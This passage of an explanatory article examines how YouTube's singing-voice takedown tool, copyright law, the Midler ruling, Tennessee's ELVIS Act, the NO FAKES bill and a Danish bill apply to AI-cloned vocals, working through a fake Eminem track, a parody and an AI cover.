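Lesser-known singers could have trouble passing YouTube's identifiability test, which requires a video to contain enough information for other people to recognize the person. A star's voice might be recognizable without a name attached, but a singer with 2,000 listeners might fail the test even if YouTube's own software had matched the voice. However, YouTube said in 2023 that there might be a "higher bar" for removing imitations of well-known people.

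### What the uploader can do

YouTube may give the uploader time to remove or edit the video before it reviews a privacy complaint. Trimming would help if the cloned voice sings only one verse, but not if it sings the whole song. Making the video private is not enough, because the uploader could make it public again.

When YouTube removes a video under this policy, the uploader does not get a strike, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. Posting another version is still risky, because YouTube warns that it suspends accounts that violate people's privacy.

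The privacy guidelines do not describe an appeal. YouTube has not said whether the August 2026 grounds on which uploaders can dispute likeness claims, such as consent, also apply to requests made through the singing-voice tool.

In the US, uploaders have a stronger position in copyright disputes than in disputes over imitated voices. If an uploader sends a valid counter-notice to a copyright claim, the service generally has to restore the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. A service that doesn't restore it risks losing its legal protection against the uploader's claims. No equivalent federal procedure exists for voices. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to explain removals and gives uploaders at least six months to complain through a free internal process.

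### Why copyright does not protect a voice

Copyright in a recording protects the particular sounds it contains. US law explicitly allows others to make a new recording that imitates those sounds, if it contains none of the original audio. A label can therefore object if a cloned song reuses its backing track, but not merely because the new vocal sounds like its artist. Whether copying old recordings to train the clone infringes copyright is a separate question.

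Singers have to rely on other laws. The best-known US case, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, began when Bette Midler declined to sing in a car commercial. Ford's advertising agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

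Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and covers simulations of it. People can sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorized. The act also covers tools whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf.

The federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. A Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). That is the last reported action on the bill, so it was apparently still awaiting a Senate vote in early December.

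US appeals courts disagree about whether the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts also blocks claims under state laws on voice and likeness. The NO FAKES bill would clarify when a platform is responsible by making it liable if it hosted a replica knowing that the person had not consented, according to S&P Global (2026).

In October, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed a ban on sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that Stampe hoped it would take effect at the New Year and make technology companies remove unlawful imitations quickly.

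On December 7, Olson (2026) already called the measure a law in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* and described it as a copyright-based tool for individuals seeking takedowns. But Stampe's target date suggests that singers could not yet rely on it in early December.

| | Who can object | To what | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Midler* (California) | Professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices | Deliberate imitation to sell a product | Does not settle whether an imitation that advertises nothing is unlawful |
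| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Anyone, their heirs, or a label with an exclusive contract | Knowingly publishing an unauthorized voice or simulation; tools made mainly for this | News, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Anyone; some labels on behalf of their artists | Distributing unauthorized replicas; tools designed mainly to make them | Includes parody, news and documentaries |
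| Danish bill | Anyone imitated | Sharing realistic digital imitations without consent | A 2025 draft made exceptions for satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism; the later bill may differ |

### A fake new single

The AI-generated Eminem track "I'm Back" is an easy case, and YouTube should remove it if he asks. Eminem is identifiable, some listeners believed the song was real, and it contains no obvious parody or commentary. Its title did not reveal that it was fake, and it had no AI label. Tangermann reported that the uploader called it a "fan-made audiovisual project" only in the description. Even if the new tool does not cover rapping, Eminem could file an ordinary privacy complaint.

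The legal position is less certain. The *Midler* case concerned a car advertisement, whereas this uploader used the voice to attract listeners to the track. A California court might consider the two uses similar enough, but the 1988 decision does not settle the question. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fits the facts better, but Eminem is a Detroit rapper, so a court would have to decide whether Tennessee law applied. He might also argue under federal trademark law that the upload misled people into thinking he had endorsed it.

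### An obvious parody

Suppose a comedian clones a country star's voice and has it sing about the outrageous price of the star's concert tickets. The tune is new, and the title includes "AI parody". The voice is realistic and the star is identifiable, but nobody is likely to mistake the song for one of the star's real releases. YouTube should leave the song up, even if the star finds it insulting.

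The ELVIS Act's parody exception should protect the comedian too, but it may not prevent an expensive lawsuit. The comedian would have less protection on YouTube if the clone sang an unlabelled endorsement of a real election candidate. The song might still be satire, but YouTube treats a false endorsement as a sensitive use of a well-known person's voice.

If the comedian had borrowed the tune of one of the singer's hits, the song's publisher could make a separate copyright claim. US courts are more willing to excuse a parody that comments on the song it copies than one that uses a famous tune to joke about something else. YouTube might therefore reject the singer's complaint about the voice and still block the video because of the tune.

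### A fan's cover sung by a clone

The hardest of the three cases is a fan's upload of one artist's hit sung in a clone of another singer's voice. The fan made the backing track and labeled the song "AI cover" in the title, so nobody is deceived. But the song does not parody or criticize anything, and the imitated singer never agreed to perform it.

YouTube should remove the cover if the singer asks. Listeners can learn from a label that the performance is artificial, but labeling it does not give the singer the control Diab promised. The fan can still show admiration for the song by singing it or by using the voice of someone who has agreed.

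YouTube might decide differently. Under the privacy factors, the fan's clear label is a reason to keep the cover up, but the realistic voice is a reason to remove it. The music factors favour removal more strongly, because the cover is neither news reporting nor a critique of synthetic vocals.

The law also varies by place. The singer has little recourse under *Midler* if the fan is not selling anything, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act has no obvious exception for a sincere cover. YouTube's privacy guidelines apply worldwide, so YouTube could remove the song even where the song is lawful. If YouTube refused the request, the song could stay online even though the singer might win a case in Tennessee.

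The publisher of the hit may prefer to leave the cover up and collect ad revenue from it. If YouTube grants the singer's request to remove the cover, the publisher loses that income.

### Who can speak for the singer

YouTube's existing rules differ on who can request removal. The music procedure is for labels and distributors, while under the privacy guidelines YouTube rejects complaints filed by a company but accepts them from a person's legal representative. Neither Houghton nor Diab explains what happens under the new tool if a label and its artist disagree.

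A singer might enjoy fans' AI covers that the label wants removed. Since Diab justified the tool as a way to give artists control, YouTube should follow the singer's wishes. The label might still be able to sue the uploader in Tennessee. If the singer had formally authorized a clone in breach of an exclusive recording contract, the singer and the label would have to settle the dispute between themselves or in court, because YouTube is poorly placed to interpret the contract.

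Managers can cause a similar problem, because management companies can enrol in the face tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube extends deepfake detection tool access to celebrities and talent agencies*. YouTube also lets anyone with manager or editor access to an enrolled person's channel report a violation without further checks, so an assistant hired to edit videos could request a removal that the singer opposed. For voices, YouTube could prevent this by asking the artist to approve each representative and notifying the artist of every request.

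After a singer's death, the privacy guidelines let a close family member complain. They have no rule for cases where one child wants a clone removed and another has licensed it, or where the singer left the rights to a foundation. Tennessee protects a voice for at least ten years after death, and the right can last longer if the heirs keep using the voice commercially. Roll Call reported that NO FAKES would include a registration procedure for people who had died in the ten years before it became law.

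### The risk to lawful songs

Artists may be most eager to remove the imitations that deserve the most protection. A singer could leave flattering covers online but request the removal of every song that mocks their politics. The tool makes this easier by collecting the imitations in one place. YouTube therefore has to judge whether each song is parody or comment, however strongly the artist objects.

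Human impressionists may also have their recordings removed if the software mistakes their singing for AI, because a reviewer may not be able to hear the difference. The ELVIS Act's definition of a voice includes a "simulation" and is not limited to AI, so a tribute singer might face a legal claim even after proving to YouTube that the performance was human.

Large penalties could make platforms more likely to remove lawful songs. Under NO FAKES, a platform that does not make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorized replicas could have to pay up to $750,000 for each one. If a platform earns $50 from a parody that is probably lawful, but sees a 1% chance of the maximum penalty for leaving it up, the expected penalty is $7,500, far more than the parody earns.

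Amy Bos of the technology industry group NetChoice made this objection in comments to Roll Call and called the bill's counter-notice system unworkable for creators. The bill's supporters say that system and the exceptions for parody and news protect free speech. YouTube supports the bill.

The exceptions will help only if platforms apply them before removing a song, or restore it quickly afterwards. A parody about this week's concert may have lost most of its audience by the time its creator wins a dispute.
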